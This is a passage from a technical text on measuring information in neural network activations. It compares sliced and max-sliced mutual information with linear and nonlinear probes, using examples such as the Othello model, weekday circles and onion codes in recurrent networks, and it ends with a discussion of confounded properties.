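Both classes have a mean of zero, so no projection shifts with the label. Their covariances differ slightly. When the label is +1, the average of h₁h₂ is the average of |h₁||h₂|, which is 2/π, and when it is −1 the average is −2/π. The variance of a projection under the two labels is therefore

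Var(v·H | Y = ±1) = 1 ± ε,  ε = 4v₁v₂/π

For two normal distributions with variances 1 + ε and 1 − ε, m(t) is about ε(t² − 1)/2. The average of (t² − 1)² is 2, so the slice carries about ε²/4 = 4v₁²v₂²/π² nats. The projections are not exactly normal, but this only affects smaller terms.

To average v₁²v₂², write the random direction as g/|g|, where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The length of g is independent of its direction. Since E[g₁²g₂²] = 1 and E[|g|⁴] = d(d + 2), the average of v₁²v₂² is 1/(d(d + 2)), and

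SMI(H; Y) ≈ 4/(π² d(d + 2))

At width 4,096 this is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. (The approximation needs small overlaps. For d = 2 it gives 0.05 nats, about half the true 0.11.)

The bias of the binned estimate with 10,000 inputs is almost 19,000 times as large. A permutation test can again subtract it, but the signal is now far smaller than the variation between shuffles. With 1,000 directions and ten bins, the test would need roughly 10 million inputs, compared with 400 for the running example. Kernel and distance measures fail on this label in much the same way.

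Hu and colleagues say that projecting the data dilutes nonlinear dependence, because a relation that is clear in the original geometry gets mixed with irrelevant variation. They also stress that slicing does not remove the dependence altogether. In the product example, the population SMI is indeed positive, but no probing dataset is likely to be large enough to show it.

The calculation extends to a label given by the sign of a product of r coordinates. The best linear approximation to the sign of a standard normal variable h is √(2/π) h. Multiplying r of these approximations and averaging over inputs with v·H = t gives

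m(t) ≈ (2/π)^(r/2) v₁v₂⋯v_r He_r(t)

where He_r is the Hermite polynomial of degree r, whose mean square is r!. For example, He₂(t) = t² − 1. The same argument about the length of g gives the average of v₁²⋯v_r², and the result is

SMI(H; Y) ≈ r! (2/π)^r / ( 2d(d + 2)⋯(d + 2r − 2) )

which shrinks as d^(−r). The table gives the values at width 4,096.

| Coordinates in the product | MI (nats) | SMI (nats) |
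|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 0.693 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With three or more coordinates, the two classes have the same mean and covariance matrix, so the distribution of a projection can differ between them only in its third or higher moments.

### Why most projections look normal

The product example is an instance of a general effect. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal. A one-dimensional normal distribution is determined by its mean and variance. If the activations under each label satisfy the conditions, a typical one-dimensional projection can therefore reveal little about the label beyond differences in mean and variance, however complex the relation is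 in the full space.

Later work made the theorem quantitative. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) treats one-dimensional projections of a fixed, finite set of vectors, and *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extends the analysis to k dimensions. *RON-Gauss* (2017), which uses the effect to release private data, cites a result by Meckes that the projections are generally close to normal when k is below 2 ln d / ln ln d, or about 8 at width 4,096. This threshold is only a rough guide at any particular width, but it suggests that projections onto a handful of dimensions will still be close to normal.

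The limit can also be a scale mixture, which combines normal distributions with different variances. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes this limit and proves that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The mixture appears when some activation vectors are much longer than others, so a property that changes the overall length remains detectable in random slices. If one label raises the standard deviation by 10% in every direction, each slice carries about 0.002 nats of information about the label at any width, more than four times the SMI of the running example.

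Goldfeld and colleagues apply the same idea to k-SMI between two vectors. Let H* and Y* be jointly normal vectors with the same covariances as H and Y. Then

k-SMI(H; Y) = k-SMI(H*; Y*) + residual

The residual measures, on average over slices, how much further the projected pairs are from normal than they would be if H and Y were independent. The normal part has a simple form in high dimension. If no direction's variance is vastly larger than another's and the correlations stay below 1, it is approximately

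k² ‖Σ_HY‖² / (2 tr(Σ_H) tr(Σ_Y))

where ‖Σ_HY‖² is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of H and those of Y, and the traces are the total variances. The numerator contains the same quantity as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion with linear kernels, so this part of k-SMI responds only to linear dependence. It typically falls at least as fast as 1/d, and faster if little is shared. For two standardised vectors of width 4,096 that share a single signal with correlation 0.9, it is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats at k = 1.

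The formula also doesn't capture how the dependence is distributed, as Hu and colleagues point out for SMI in general. If 81 separate correlations of 0.1 replace the single correlation of 0.9, the squared correlations still add up to 0.81, so the approximate SMI is unchanged, but the MI drops from 0.83 to 0.41 nats.

Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the residual vanishes as both widths grow, under these conditions:

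- The squared length of the activation vectors varies little between inputs, with a relative deviation of order 1/√d.
- Two randomly chosen activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical inner product of order √d when the coordinates have unit variance.
- The joint density is smooth enough, in the sense that its Fisher information stays bounded.

For centred activations, the second condition requires the participation ratio to grow in proportion to the width. Trained networks can fall far short of this. The middle layers of Oskin's models had a participation ratio of about ten at a width of 768, so many random slices of such layers may be clearly non-normal.

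The guarantee is also weak at realistic widths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the residual shrinks as d^(−1/4) + d^(−1/(2(k+1))). For k = 1 and d = 4,096, each term is 0.125, while the normal part is typically of order 1/4,096 or less, so the theorem does not establish that the normal part dominates. Goldfeld and colleagues leave the sharp rate as an open problem. The theorem also does not cover a binary label, which has no density. In the product example, all the covariances with the label are zero, so the entire SMI is residual, and it shrinks as 1/d², much faster than the bound.

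### Saturation

When Y is a vector too, SMI can stop responding to stronger dependence. *Curse of Slicing* works this out for two standard normal vectors of width d in which each coordinate of H has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of Y and is independent of the others. The MI is the sum over coordinates:

I(H; Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²)

For random directions v and w, the projections v·H and w·Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ(v·w). Averaging their MI gives

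SMI(H; Y) = −½ E[ ln(1 − ρ²(v·w)²) ] = (ρ²/(2d)) · ₃F₂(1, 1, 3/2; d/2 + 1, 2; ρ²)

where ₃F₂ is a generalised hypergeometric function, which is very close to 1 when d is large. As ρ approaches 1, the MI goes to infinity, but the SMI approaches a finite limit of at most 3/(d − 1). At width 4,096 the limit is about 1/(2d):

| Correlation ρ | MI (nats) | SMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 589 | 0.000031 |
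| 0.9 | 3,401 | 0.000099 |
| 0.99 | 8,022 | 0.000120 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.000122 |

When ρ increases from 0.9 to 0.99, the MI more than doubles, while the SMI rises by about a fifth. Increasing ρ to 1, which makes the relation exact, raises the SMI by only another 2%.

The loss in this example comes from pairing each projection v·H with a random projection of Y, which is almost unrelated to it because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The choice of v alone does not cause the loss, since by symmetry every v·H is equally informative about the full vector Y.

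To see whether the pattern depends on normality, *Curse of Slicing* tested four families of distributions: correlated normal, correlated uniform, smoothed uniform and log-gamma-exponential. The dimension varied, all coordinates contributed equal MI, and the estimates used 10,000 samples, 128 pairs of directions and ten repetitions. In every family, SMI reached a plateau early, and the plateau's height fell roughly as 1/d. The plateau persisted with k = 2 and k = 3, and even with k = d − 1, where each projection drops a single dimension. Randomising the distributions' parameters made the log-gamma-exponential family less prone to it. In that case, the coordinates with more MI also had larger variance, so random projections gave them more weight. All four families are synthetic and have a simple structure, and the closed form holds only for the normal case.

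With a binary label there is no second projection to mismatch, and the problem is reversed. Raising δ from 4 to 8 in the running example increases the MI from 0.63 to its ceiling of 0.693 nats, but quadruples the SMI from 0.0005 to 0.002 nats. The SMI keeps growing with class separation long after the activations determine the label almost perfectly.

### Redundancy

A random slice mixes all the coordinates, so a signal is best preserved when many coordinates repeat it. Suppose H and Y are vectors of 4,096 coordinates with correlation ρ = 0.9 between matching pairs, as in the table. Replacing every coordinate of each vector with a copy of its first discards nearly all the information they share, and the MI falls from 3,401 to 0.83 nats. But the SMI rises from 0.0001 to 0.83 nats, because every slice is now a multiple of the first coordinate. *Curse of Slicing* calls this tendency to increase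 with repetition, even when information is lost, a redundancy bias.

The same paper demonstrates this with a noisy channel. A source produces five almost identical numbers, each nearly the sum of the same five independent signals. The sender rescales them by either standardising or whitening, and the channel adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. Standardising gives every number a variance of 1 but leaves them almost identical, so the channel transmits one signal five times. Whitening also makes the numbers uncorrelated, so the channel transmits five different signals. The table gives the estimated dependence between the channel's input and output, in nats.

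| Source signals | Rescaling | MI | SMI | k-SMI, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Standardised | 3.04 | 1.82 | 2.46 |
| Uniform | Whitened | 7.48 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Normal | Standardised | 3.04 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Normal | Whitened | 7.49 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

Whitening more than doubled the estimated MI for the uniform signals and cut the SMI by a factor of about 11. The MI figures are nearest-neighbour estimates, and the true contrast is probably larger. For whitened normal signals, the exact MI is (5/2) ln 101 = 11.5 nats, well above the estimate of 7.49. The SMI of 0.14 agrees with the closed form for d = 5.

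Redundancy bias matters most when SMI is used as a training objective. In another experiment in *Curse of Slicing*, a network compressed images of handwritten digits to two numbers while maximising the dependence between image and output. Maximising MI produced separate clusters with little redundancy between the two numbers, but maximising SMI made the representation collapse within ten passes over the data. Goldfeld and colleagues avoided collapse when they used k-SMI to train an image generator whose images had to reveal a hidden code. The code came to control which digit appeared, with both one-dimensional and five-dimensional slices. The generator also had to produce realistic images, which may have ruled out degenerate solutions.

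In measurements of a trained network, the bias mainly distorts comparisons between layers. Suppose one layer matches the running example, with δ = 4 and equal noise in 4,096 directions, while another has a weaker signal, δ = 2, but its activations vary in only 20 directions.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in which activations vary | 4,096 | 20 |
| Best accuracy | 97.7% | 84.1% |
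| MI (nats) | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| SMI (nats) | 0.0005 | 0.023 |

SMI is almost 50 times higher for the second layer, although that layer contains about half as much information about the property and a linear probe does worse on it. Rescaling the layers to equal total variance would not change their SMI. Even with identical class separation, a layer of width 768 would have more than five times the SMI of a layer of width 4,096.

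*Curse of Slicing* raises this concern about several studies that track SMI through a network, including those of Wongso and colleagues. With SMI alone, we cannot tell whether an increase from one layer to the next reflects a change in dependence, width or redundancy, or whether a flat curve reflects saturation. Comparing one layer at different points in training holds the width fixed, but redundancy can still change as training concentrates the variance in fewer directions. If we instead fit a direction on one part of the data and measure the MI along it on another, the result does not depend on the width in this way, provided that the first part is large enough to find the direction.

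### SMI as a separate measure

Goldfeld and Greenewald offer SMI as a separate measure, not as an approximation to MI, so an SMI of 0.0005 nats doesn't have to be close to an MI of 0.63. *Curse of Slicing* accepts this but objects that SMI and MI can move in opposite directions, which is a problem for any measure of dependence, whatever its units.

In the product example, the reply is more convincing for some uses of SMI than for others. As a test of independence, SMI has the right population value, above zero, but distinguishing it from zero takes millions of inputs. SMI works better as a measure of how easily a linear readout can extract the label. Suppose the next layer computes h₁h₂ and stores it as an extra coordinate. The MI remains 0.693 nats, but a linear probe can now predict the label perfectly. The SMI changes in the right direction, rising about 2,000-fold to 0.00005 nats. Goldfeld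 and Greenewald regard such increases as a strength.

The noisy channel shows that this interpretation can fail. Whitening lets a linear decoder recover all five source signals instead of little more than their sum, yet it lowers SMI. Linear features raise SMI only when they account for a large share of the total variance.

### Larger slices

Projecting onto more dimensions retains more of the dependence. To see how much more in the product example, let P be the projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace, with entries P_ij. The slice's MI is about (2/π²)(P₁₁P₂₂ + P₁₂²). Goldfeld and colleagues work out averages of this kind from the symmetry of random projections. For k much smaller than d, the result is

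k-SMI(H; Y) ≈ 2k(k + 1)/(π² d²)

The table gives values at width 4,096. The one for k = 1,000 includes higher-order terms.

| k | k-SMI of the product example (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 4,096 | 0.693 |

The dependence involves only two dimensions, so a single plane (k = 2) contains all the information, but random sampling will not find it. A random subspace has to be nearly the whole space before it reliably contains both dimensions, and recovering half the information would take a k of more than nine tenths of the width. The analyst would then have to estimate MI in thousands of dimensions, which slicing was meant to avoid.

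### Chosen slices

Max-sliced mutual information (mSMI) searches for the most informative projection. On the product example, the best single direction is one of the two diagonals. Let a and b be the projections onto them, so that the label is positive exactly when |a| exceeds |b|. Because |a| and |b| are independent and have the same distribution, the probability of a positive label given a is itself uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The remaining entropy is therefore

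S(Y|a) = −∫₀¹ [ p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ] dp = ½

which leaves an MI of 0.193 nats, 28% of the total. The plane that contains both coordinates recovers all 0.693 nats, so mSMI with k = 2 equals the MI at any width. This is a real advantage over random slices, whose values fall to almost nothing.

More complicated labels need more dimensions. When the label is the sign of a product of three coordinates, no plane recovers all the information about it, because the label changes sign somewhere along every direction the plane leaves out. A plane can still recover at least 0.193 nats, for example the one spanned by h₁ and the diagonal of h₂ and h₃. In general, recovering all the information about the sign of a product of r coordinates requires k = r. The analyst does not know r beforehand, and an mSMI estimate may stop rising with k only because the search missed a more informative projection.

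Tsur and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for pairs of vectors. When k is much smaller than the number of signals the vectors share, mSMI misses part of the dependence and may detect it less well than average slicing. In their independence tests, the vectors had 10 or 20 dimensions and shared signals of 4 or 6 dimensions, respectively. mSMI outperformed average slicing for k above 2, especially with few samples. Their experiment with halves of digit images shows that a single direction can be of little use. With k = 1, a classifier that used the mSMI projection had an accuracy of 27%, compared with 26% for canonical correlation analysis. With k = 20, the accuracies were 79% and 70%.

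For a fixed k, mSMI can also decrease when MI increases. Two normal vectors with a single correlation of 0.9 have an MI and an mSMI of 0.83 nats. If they instead have 300 separate correlations of 0.1, MI rises to 1.51 nats, while mSMI with k = 1 drops to 0.005. This does not happen when Y is a single number that depends linearly on H, because one weighted sum of H's coordinates can then combine any number of weakly related coordinates.

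The larger practical difficulty is finding the projection. In the product example, the objective at a random starting direction is around 10⁻⁸ nats and almost flat, so its gradient gives an optimiser very little guidance. Comparing the covariance matrices of the two classes is more promising. Averaging the products h_i h_j, with the sign flipped for negative labels, gives a matrix whose only nonzero entries in the population are the 2/π linking h₁ and h₂. Its leading eigenvectors are the two diagonals. In a finite sample, noise in the other entries can hide them. A rough calculation from random-matrix theory suggests that they start to emerge at about π²d/4 inputs, or 10,000 at width 4,096. A reliable estimate would take several times as many, which is still far fewer than the 10 million for SMI. For products of three or more coordinates, the class covariances are equal, so this method finds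 nothing.

Tsur and colleagues also allow nonlinear slices. A slice that computes h₁h₂ recovers all the information in a single number, but finding it means searching over nonlinear functions of 4,096 coordinates. For a categorical label, this search amounts to training a nonlinear probe.

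## Properties encoded nonlinearly in trained networks

Logistic regression cannot detect a label given by the product of two coordinates, and at realistic sample sizes random slices can't either. How much this matters depends on how often trained networks encode properties this way. In most of the documented cases from large language models, a linear readout recovers the property, though sometimes only after the analyst changes the label. The clearest exceptions come from small networks. This record may be skewed because researchers have searched mostly with linear tools.

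### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims: every feature of the input lies along a line, and the activation vector is a sum of a few such features. In symbols,

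h(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i

where f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in input x, and v_i is a fixed direction of length 1. There can be far more features than dimensions, so the directions are only nearly perpendicular, and most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

If the property Y is one of these features, projecting onto its direction recovers it, apart from some interference:

v_i·h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (v_i·v_j)

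Two random directions at width 4,096 typically have an inner product of about 1/64. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the interference would be about 0.16, which is small compared with a feature of strength 1.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong form, that they encode all concepts linearly. Even if the strong form is true, a linear probe may fail to find the analyst's label. For example, the network may have a direction for each of two features, while the label depends on their product.

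### An argument from architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers favours linear codes. The last step of a transformer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of activations, and attention heads pass information between tokens through linear maps. Suppose one of these readouts, w·h, where h is the vector of activations, is the same in all contexts where some feature has the same value. The activations in two contexts that share a feature value can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activations that carries the feature to this readout therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

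The theorem assumes that a linear readout can decode the feature, which is most of what a sceptic would want it to prove. It does not cover properties that the network uses only inside its feed-forward layers, which apply nonlinear functions and can combine several features.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output. The model was right about 95% of the time on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, where guessing would give about 1%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the network had arranged the numbers in a circle. A linear output would have required the answer to be linearly readable at the last layer. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can work without a linear code when no later computation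 requires one. Standard language models do have linear outputs, but this constrains only the information that those outputs read.

### Othello, with two sets of labels

The best-known reversal concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 on 20 million random legal games. Its input was only the list of moves, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether its activations encoded the board state, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

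Linear probes on the trained network were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, little better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but were wrong at least 25% of the time on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These are their best accuracies at any layer:

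| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Own, opponent's, empty | 99.6% |

The players alternate, so a disc's colour is the product of two signs, one for whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and one for which colour that player has. The activations contain a direction for the first sign, but a linear probe cannot multiply it by the second. This explains the linear probe's 75% accuracy. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. Training separate linear probes for odd and even moves should also recover the colours, because ownership determines colour within each group.

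*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports nearly identical results with the new labels. Accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last, and a linear probe worked even on a one-layer model.

Nanda and colleagues also used the linear directions to edit the network's representation of the board. The linear description was simpler than Li and colleagues' nonlinear one and worked at least as well for editing. Adding a direction to the activations to flip a disc left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, left 0.12, and making no edit left 2.72.

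The first study's probes correctly showed that the activations depend nonlinearly on the colour of each disc. Whether the encoding counts as linear depends on which label one takes to be natural. Nanda and colleagues give the analogy of a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The activation is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

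### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues challenged the claim that every feature lies along a line. They looked for multidimensional features that no rotation can split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To test a two-dimensional feature for independence, they estimated the mutual information between its two axes at every rotation and took the minimum. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found planes in which the days of the week or the months of the year lie in order around a circle.

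They then tested whether models use these circles on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B 29, and on months the two models answered 125 and 143 of 144. To find the circle for the days, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to the point

( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

where α numbers the days. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a question about the other day.

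A circle like this is nonlinear only in a limited sense, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because it lies in a plane. A linear classifier with one score per day can identify all seven days. A linear regression that predicts the number of the day does worse, since the numbers jump from 6 back to 0 at one point on the circle. For m evenly spaced points, the share of variance it explains is

R² = 6 / ( (m² − 1) sin²(π/m) )

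If the days of the week or the months of the year are evenly spaced around a circle in activation space, position on the circle determines the day or month exactly. However, a linear regression that predicts the day's number (1 to 7) from this position explains only 66% of the variance, and one that predicts the month's number (1 to 12) explains 63%. Predicting the cosine and sine of the angle instead raises this to 100%. A single straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any run of neighbouring days from the others, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five.

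Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations towards Tuesday. If so, a probe for time of day would have to read an angle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. They gave the model sentences with 22 clock hours on each day of the week. Only 0.2% of the variation between hours lay in the plane of the circle. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but the hour shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

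Moving the activations up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The hour thus has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to that plane, so its encoding is closer to linear than a continuous ring would be.

Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. They caution that the model's output scores for weekday names account for part of this pattern, and that days are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

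A count is a better test of curvature because it has many ordered values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. As the number of characters in the current line grew, the model's activations moved along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors. A hundred counts spaced one unit apart take up 99 units on a straight line but fit on a circle of radius 16. As with the days, a regression onto the count itself can understate the dependence, while a linear classifier with one score per range of counts may recover most of it.

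### Codes based on magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that fits the linear hypothesis much less well. They trained recurrent networks with gated units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory. All of them learned the task, and the smallest, with 48 memory dimensions, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

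The team first searched for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the memory vector and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only that token changed. Next they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

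Neither kind of edit worked in the smallest networks. The gates in these networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, which suggested that the networks added each token's vector to the memory at a different scale. To test this, the team replaced token A at position j with token B by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a factor that depended on j. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

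| Memory dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per token pair | Scale depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A one-dimensional version shows why such a code is hard to read linearly. The number x = b₁/2 + b₂/4 stores two random bits and can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A threshold at 0.375 recovers b₁ exactly. But b₂ alternates between 0 and 1 as x increases, so the best threshold for b₂ is right only 75% of the time, even though x determines both bits. A decoder can recover b₂ by first finding b₁ and then subtracting b₁/2 from x. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onions because each layer has to be removed before the next can be read.

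These results are a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but they come from editing the memory rather than from probe accuracy. Also, only networks with little room in memory relied on the onion code alone. Large language models are much wider but have far more to store, so it isn't obvious which of these networks they resemble.

### Nonlinear probes that leave the conclusion unchanged

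In other studies, nonlinear probes made little difference. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and probed its activations for six spatial relations. Linear probes were almost perfect and did as well as nonlinear ones. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because the sentences state the relation outright, which makes the task easy, and a linear probe near 100% leaves a nonlinear one almost no room to improve. Adding the relations' directions to the activations changed the model's answer as intended in 74% of cases overall, but in only 5% for "behind".

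In the viewpoint study by Yang and colleagues, nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones for both models. With either type of probe, however, accuracy was higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for LLaMA2-7B and followed the same trend across layers. A linear probe was good enough for ranking models and layers, but it underestimated how much information the activations contained about the viewer's direction.

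### Unrestricted maps

If linear probes can miss a dependence, it is tempting to use the most flexible readout available. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show where this leads in a related method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm:

1. Choose an algorithm for the task and an intermediate variable that it computes.
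2. Learn an invertible map from the network's activations to a new set of coordinates, and assign some of these to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the variable's coordinates from one run to the other, and map the result back to activations.
4. Check whether the network's output changes in the way the algorithm predicts. The share of cases in which it does is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

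Researchers usually require the map to be linear, although the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map without this restriction can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues prove almost surely holds for transformer language models. Intuitively, an unrestricted map can work out the input from the activations, run the algorithm and store the intermediate values in the new coordinates.

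Experiments with flexible maps largely matched the theorem's prediction. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and also succeeded on trained models too small to do it. In a separate experiment with small networks, the original study had found the first layer easiest to match to the algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

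Sutter and colleagues conclude that if maps don't have to be linear, there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes leads to a similar problem.

This does not rule out using small nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues' probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained Othello model and at least 25% on a randomly initialized one. A probe that had computed the board by itself should have done well on both. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity required may be informative even when a perfect match is not. Researchers can reduce the risk of attributing the probe's computation to the network by fixing the probe's size in advance, repeating the measurement on an untrained network, and checking the probe's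 selectivity.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

An analyst with labelled activations can check for a nonlinear code directly. The comparison uses three probes. The first is logistic regression. The second adds a limited number of squared projections to its score:

z = w·h + b + Σ_{j=1}^{r} c_j (a_j·h)²

A full quadratic probe at width 4,096 would need 8.4 million weights for the squares and products of coordinates. This version needs about 33,000 with r = 8, and r = 2 is enough to represent a product of two coordinates, because h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)². The third probe adds a hidden layer of 100 units to the linear score. Both nonlinear probes contain the linear one, so if their training starts from the logistic-regression weights, they begin no worse than the linear probe.

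1. Choose the layer and the token position on separate data. Split the rest into training, validation and test sets, keep related inputs together, and use the same split for all three probes.
2. Tune each probe's penalty and stopping point on the validation set, with as much care for the linear probe as for the others, and calibrate the scores there.
3. For each test input i, compute the cross-entropy loss in nats under the linear probe and subtract the loss under a nonlinear one. Call the difference D_i.
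4. Report the average difference G and its 95% interval, G ± 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the D_i and n is the number of test inputs.
5. Shuffle the labels, repeat steps 2 to 4, and do this many times to see what gaps arise by chance.

If G is 0.03 nats on 2,000 test inputs and s is 0.3, the interval runs from 0.017 to 0.043 nats. Taking the difference on each input gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate averages, because both probes tend to do poorly on the same inputs. If the inputs come in related groups, the analyst should average D_i within each group first and use the number of groups as n. The interval doesn't account for variation from training, so the whole procedure is worth repeating with several splits and random seeds.

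Shuffling removes both the linear and the nonlinear dependence, so the baseline in step 5 shows only what overfitting and errors in the procedure can produce. A stricter baseline keeps the linear dependence. The analyst draws new labels at random using the probabilities from the fitted linear probe, then refits all three probes to them. The resulting gaps are those to expect if the log-odds of the label were a weighted sum of the activations.

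A gap above both baselines shows that the nonlinear probe extracts information that the linear probe misses. A gain from the quadratic probe suggests that the property is encoded through a product or a difference in spread. If only the probe with a hidden layer helps, the encoding may be more complicated, or the label's probability may follow an unusual curve along a single direction. The Othello results suggest looking next for a related label, or a second variable such as whose turn it is, that closes the gap.

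A gap near zero between the performance of the nonlinear probes and the linear probe is harder to interpret, because the nonlinear probes may have had too little data. The analyst can test this with an artificial label made from the same activations, such as the sign of the product of two principal components. If the nonlinear probes cannot learn that label from the same number of inputs, their failure to beat the linear probe on the real label is not evidence that the network encodes the property linearly.

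## Confounded properties and information the network does not use

A probe that predicts a label accurately can still be misleading for two reasons. The activations may respond to something that is correlated with the property in the dataset, such as text length, rather than to the property itself. The network may also encode the property but never use it. A better estimator doesn't fix either problem, because the measured dependence is real in both cases.

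### Conditional dependence

Suppose an analyst has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and most of the harmful ones are long. One activation is high for 90% of long prompts and 10% of short ones, regardless of what the prompts ask for.

| Length | Label | Prompts | Activation high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Harmful | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Long | Harmless | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Short | Harmful | 100 | 10 (10%) |
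| Short | Harmless | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | Harmful | 500 | 370 (74%) |
| All | Harmless | 500 | 130 (26%) |

An analyst who ignores length can predict harmfulness from this activation with 74% accuracy, and the mutual information (MI) between the two is 0.12 nats. But among prompts of the same length, the activation contains no information about harmfulness.

Conditional MI captures this. If Z is the third variable, here length, then

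I(H; Y | Z) = S(Y|Z) − S(Y|H, Z)

which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning H when Z is already known. In the table it is zero.

Conditional probing estimates this quantity with two probes, one trained on Z alone and one on Z and H together. The estimate is the first probe's test loss minus the second's. In the example, the best probe on length alone has a loss of 0.50 nats, and adding the activation leaves the loss at 0.50. The probe on Z has to be flexible. If harmful prompts tended to be either very short or very long, a probe linear in length would miss the pattern, and the estimate would count it as information added by the activations. Measurement errors in Z cause a similar problem. If the network responds to the number of tokens, controlling for the number of characters leaves some of the confounding in place.

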